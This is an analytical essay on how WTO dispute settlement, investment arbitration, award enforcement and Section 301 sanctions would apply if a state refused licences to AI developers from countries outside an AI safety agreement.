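The transition period mainly protects existing investments. A sudden ban could leave F with a data center built for training runs it is no longer allowed to carry out. Eighteen months would give F time to correct security faults, finish contracts or find another use for its chips. If a model posed an immediate danger, A could still stop that model while F's application was pending. The Montreal Protocol gave many developing countries, where change was harder, ten extra years to meet its controls.

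A should apply the same approach when a state leaves the agreement. If B withdrew, its developers would keep their licenses as long as they passed audits and admitted inspectors. A could review a license early if B's withdrawal ended those inspections, but the withdrawal alone would not cancel it.

These changes would leave A with some legal risk. D could still challenge the audit as too strict, or show that only foreign developers had to change how they worked. A would also give up the power to shut F out merely to make D join. If the parties considered that power essential, using it lawfully against D would require a waiver, a Security Council resolution, or proof that an existing exception applied.

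## What follows if a licensing measure breaches the rules

Suppose A keeps refusing developers from non-parties, and D and F both challenge the refusal. D wants the WTO to make A change its rule. F wants A to pay for what the refusal cost its data center. Their chances of success depend as much on who A and D are as on the merits of their claims.

### A WTO complaint from start to finish

D begins by requesting consultations with A. If they fail to settle the matter within 60 days, D can ask the Dispute Settlement Body, on which all WTO members sit, to set up a panel. A can block the first request, but if D asks again, the panel is set up unless every member, including D, agrees not to.

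Brazil has reached this stage in a complaint about additional US duties of 25 percent and 12.5 percent on its goods. Consultations on September 25, 2026, failed, and the United States objected to Brazil's first panel request on November 24, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). Brazil only needs to make a second request to get a panel.

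Panels are slow. China complained about the Inflation Reduction Act in March 2024, and the panel ruled 22 months later. An AI developer that could not train large models for that long would fall far behind its competitors.

If D wins and A does not appeal, members adopt the report almost automatically. A then has a reasonable period to comply, normally no more than 15 months. A could no longer exclude developers on the ground that D is outside the agreement, but it could still require F to take the safety audit. If D had proved only that the audit procedure was unfair, A could repeat the audit properly and refuse F a licence again.

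If A does not comply, it can offer compensation, usually better access for D's other exports. Otherwise D can ask for permission to retaliate by suspending trade obligations of equivalent value. D should first try to retaliate in the same service sector, for example by restricting A's cloud companies. If that would be impractical or ineffective, it can turn to other services, and then to goods or intellectual property.

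Retaliation works badly for small countries. After the United States failed to comply with the ruling in *US – Gambling*, Antigua asked to suspend obligations worth $3.4 billion a year. In 2007 arbitrators allowed $21 million a year. They let Antigua suspend protection for American intellectual property because blocking imports would mostly have hurt Antigua. Antigua did not do so.

Brazil did better in a dispute over American cotton subsidies. It won permission to retaliate and threatened to suspend protection for American patents and copyrights. The United States then agreed in 2010 to pay $147 million a year into a fund for Brazilian cotton growers, and it paid another $300 million in 2014 to end the dispute.

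### Appeals to a body with no members

A can prevent retaliation by appealing to the WTO Appellate Body, which cannot hear the case. Each appeal needs three members, and the Appellate Body has been unable to take new cases since December 2019, when the terms of two of its last three members ended. It now has no members. Diplomats call this appealing "into the void". Once a party appeals, the Dispute Settlement Body does not adopt the panel report (*Arbitration in the WTO*, Kluwer Arbitration Blog, 2020), so A has no binding ruling to obey and D cannot ask to retaliate.

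The seats are empty because the United States blocks every proposal to start filling them. It blocked the 100th in September 2026, according to Law360's *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time*, and the 102nd on November 24, when 132 members supported the proposal. The United States says the Appellate Body created rights and obligations that members had never agreed to, and it has listed 56 examples from 2000 to 2019. Many trade lawyers would agree about some rulings, such as the one that treated a gambling ban as a quota of zero. But the blockade also lets the United States escape rulings on much clearer breaches. For example, it appealed the Inflation Reduction Act report on February 23, 2026, although it had never disputed the breach.

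Other governments do the same. Naidu counts more than 30 appeals into the void, over half of them by developing countries. The European Union filed one in November 2025 in a dispute with Indonesia over subsidies. It defended the appeal in the EEAS's *EU STATEMENTS AT THE DISPUTE SETTLEMENT BODY MEETING, 24 February 2026* (2026), saying that the panel had made serious legal errors and that Indonesia had repeatedly declined to use arbitration instead. A could therefore leave D without a remedy even if A were not a superpower.

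D might have other options. If A and D both belong to a regional agreement such as the CPTPP, D could use that agreement's panels, whose reports are final. Some governments have also given themselves the power to retaliate without WTO permission. A 2021 regulation lets the European Union do so when it wins before a panel and the other side appeals to the WTO's non-functioning Appellate Body. In October 2026 WTO members discussed making panel reports final, but they would probably need American support to adopt the change.

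### The interim appeal arrangement

Nineteen WTO members set up a substitute in April 2020, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA). Participants agree to take appeals in disputes with each other to arbitrators, whose award is binding. The winner can use the ordinary WTO procedures for compliance and retaliation.

By September 2026 the arrangement had 62 members accounting for 60.4 percent of world trade, according to The Brussels Times' *EU welcomes Cambodia to WTO arbitration scheme* (2026). Arbitrators drawn at random from a standing pool of ten hear each appeal. In *The MPIA and the Future of WTO Dispute Settlement*, Sumana and Van den Bossche (2025) expect the Appellate Body to remain out of action for years and hope that all WTO members will eventually join the arrangement.

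Several major AI states belong to the MPIA, including China, the European Union and its member states, Japan, Canada and Singapore. The United Kingdom joined in 2025 because it saw no immediate prospect of ending the deadlock over the WTO's Appellate Body, according to the IELP Blog's *The UK Joins the MPIA* (2025). The United States, India and South Korea are not among the participants listed in Global Affairs Canada's *Joint statement by WTO Members participating in the MPIA* (2026).

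If China refused a license to a French developer, the European Union could therefore take the case through a binding appeal. In July 2025, for example, arbitrators under the arrangement ruled largely for the European Union in a technology dispute over Chinese court orders that stopped patent owners from suing abroad. But if China refused an American developer, or the United States a Chinese one, the losing government could still block the ruling by appealing to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has no members to hear the case.

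### Collecting an investment award

F's route avoids these problems because it does not depend on A's cooperation or D's power to retaliate. More than 150 states belong to the ICSID Convention, which requires each member to enforce the money owed under an ICSID award as if its own courts had ordered the payment. F could enforce most other awards under the New York Convention of 1958, which allows courts to refuse enforcement only for limited reasons, such as an unfair procedure. India has not joined ICSID, so an award against India would normally fall under the New York Convention.

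F could therefore look for A's property abroad, but it would have to find commercial assets, because most countries protect embassies, military equipment and other property that a foreign state uses for public purposes from seizure.

Collecting an award can take years. Spain cut its subsidies for renewable energy in the early 2010s, and investors responded with about 50 arbitration claims. Spain lost many of them and resisted paying, so investors have gone to courts in several countries to collect. In one case, a federal judge in Washington ordered Spain to pay more than €106 million ($121 million), according to Law360's *Spain Ordered To Pay Blasket Over €106M In Energy Dispute*. The original investor was Eurus Energy, a Japanese company, but the judgment went to Blasket Renewable Investments. F could similarly sell its award to a company willing to spend years pursuing A.

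Two European investors asked Australian courts to enforce a €101 million award against Spain. Australia's High Court ruled in 2023 that Spain had given up its immunity from enforcement proceedings by joining the ICSID Convention. Spain kept the separate immunity that protects its property from seizure, so the investors still had to find assets they could legally seize.

Spain also argues that EU law prevents it from paying, and in 2025 the European Commission decided that paying the €101 million award would be illegal state aid. The parties to an AI agreement might create a similar obstacle by promising not to compensate developers they exclude, but courts in other countries would probably still enforce F's award.

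Some governments eventually pay the awards against them. In October 2026, South Korea said it would accept an arbitration award in favor of the American hedge fund Elliott over the 2015 merger of two Samsung affiliates, according to The Korea Herald's *S. Korea accepts int'l arbitration in favor of Elliott in Samsung merger case* (2026).

### Which AI states have investment treaties with each other

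None of this helps F unless its home state has a suitable treaty with A, and many of the leading AI states have no such treaty with each other.

| Pair of states | Main agreement | Can a developer bring arbitration? |
|---|---|---|
| United States and China | None | No |
| United States and France, Germany, the United Kingdom or Japan | No modern investment treaty | No |
| United States and India | None | No |
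| United States and Canada | USMCA | No |
| United States and South Korea | Free trade agreement in force since 2012 | Yes |
| China and France or Germany | Bilateral investment treaties | Yes |
| China and the United Kingdom | Bilateral treaty of 1986 | Only over the amount of compensation for expropriation |
| China and Japan or South Korea | Three-way investment agreement of 2012 | Yes |
| United Kingdom and Japan | CPTPP | Yes |

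The United States and China began negotiating an investment treaty in 2008 but never concluded one. If A were the United States and F a Chinese developer, F would have no claim of its own, and the United States could block any WTO ruling by appealing it to the Appellate Body, which can no longer hear appeals. An American developer in China would be in much the same position. Legal remedies are therefore weakest between the two states with the most leading developers.

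A Chinese developer might try to gain protection under the agreement between the United States and South Korea by owning its American data center through a South Korean subsidiary. But the agreement lets each country deny protection to a company that is controlled by outsiders and has no substantial business in the other country, so a mere holding company would probably not be protected.

Chinese developers are better protected in Europe than American ones. A Chinese company that lost a license in Germany could bring an arbitration claim, while an American company would have to rely on German courts and its own government.

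### Pressure outside tribunals

The American government can also use Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974 to impose tariffs and other sanctions on countries whose practices it considers unjustifiable, unreasonable or discriminatory. An "unreasonable" practice does not have to break any trade agreement, so a licensing measure that complied with every WTO rule could still lead to sanctions.

The United States has used this power, or threatened to, over several foreign technology rules:

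- **Brazil.** In July 2025 the US Trade Representative opened an investigation that covered digital trade, electronic payments and what USTR (2025) called attacks on American social media companies. It led to the 25 percent duty that Brazil is now challenging at the WTO.
- **European service companies.** In December 2025 the same office threatened fees or restrictions on foreign services in response to EU digital rules. It named several European companies, including the French AI developer Mistral, according to Accounting Today's *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax*.
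- **The EU fine on Google.** On July 24, 2026, a day after the European Union fined Google €890 million under its digital competition rules, President Trump announced an investigation of EU trade practices. Superville and Binkley (2026), in *Trump says the US will investigate EU trade practices*, report that Trump also predicted a "substantial" tariff.

The threat against Mistral is the closest to licensing, because it would have penalized one developer for rules that its home government supported. If A refused to license an American developer, the United States could retaliate against A's AI companies.

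The pressure has also led South Korea to promise, in its recent trade deal with the United States, not to discriminate against American companies in digital services policy, according to ITIF (2026), an American technology policy think tank. ITIF doubts that such promises are enough, so it wants more investigations. It is an advocate for sanctions, but the Korean promise shows that a government may limit its technology rules without any ruling against it.

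Unilateral sanctions can themselves break WTO rules, because members must settle disputes over those rules through the WTO instead of deciding alone that another member is at fault. Brazil makes this argument in its complaint against the United States. But if Brazil wins, the United States can block that ruling too, by appealing to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has no members to hear the appeal.

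### Whether the rules still matter

Naidu argues that the WTO's enforcement system favors states that can ignore its rulings without serious consequences. By Naidu's account, the United States ran a prohibited subsidy program worth hundreds of billions of dollars, lost the case and faces no real pressure to comply. A small country could do little even with a working Appellate Body, because its market is too small for its retaliation to hurt. The argument is persuasive about what happens after a ruling, but the many appeals by developing countries show that smaller states can also escape rulings.

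Robert Wolfe, a Canadian trade scholar, takes the opposite view in Trade β Blog's *Why a stronger WTO is needed* (2026), arguing that critics notice breaches and overlook ordinary compliance. About 72 percent of world trade in goods still takes place on most-favored-nation terms, panels continue to rule, and governments notified the WTO of thousands of new or changed measures in 2025. The 72 percent figure is weaker evidence for AI licensing than it looks, because it covers goods, not services, and governments may keep equal tariffs for convenience rather than because the law requires them.

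The EU narrowed the AI Act's source-code provisions without a dispute, which makes the change better evidence that trade law can influence AI rules. A large state that could ignore a ruling may still listen to its trade lawyers while it writes a law, when a clause is easy to change.

Rulings can also help governments bargain. China won a panel report against Türkiye's restrictions on Chinese electric vehicles in July 2026. The two countries have since asked the WTO to delay adopting the report until December 17 while they look for a settlement. D could use a report against A in the same way, for example to obtain an inspection agreement that would let F apply for a license.

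Smaller states have more reason to write a cautious license. If A were small, it could not easily afford a large investment award or withstand retaliation from a major trading partner. It would be safer requiring a published audit than banning non-parties' developers, and it should join the interim appeal arrangement so that it could enforce its own rights against other members. Neither step would protect it from a Section 301 tariff if it refused an American developer. It might therefore license an American developer that failed the audit, even though trade law would allow it to refuse.
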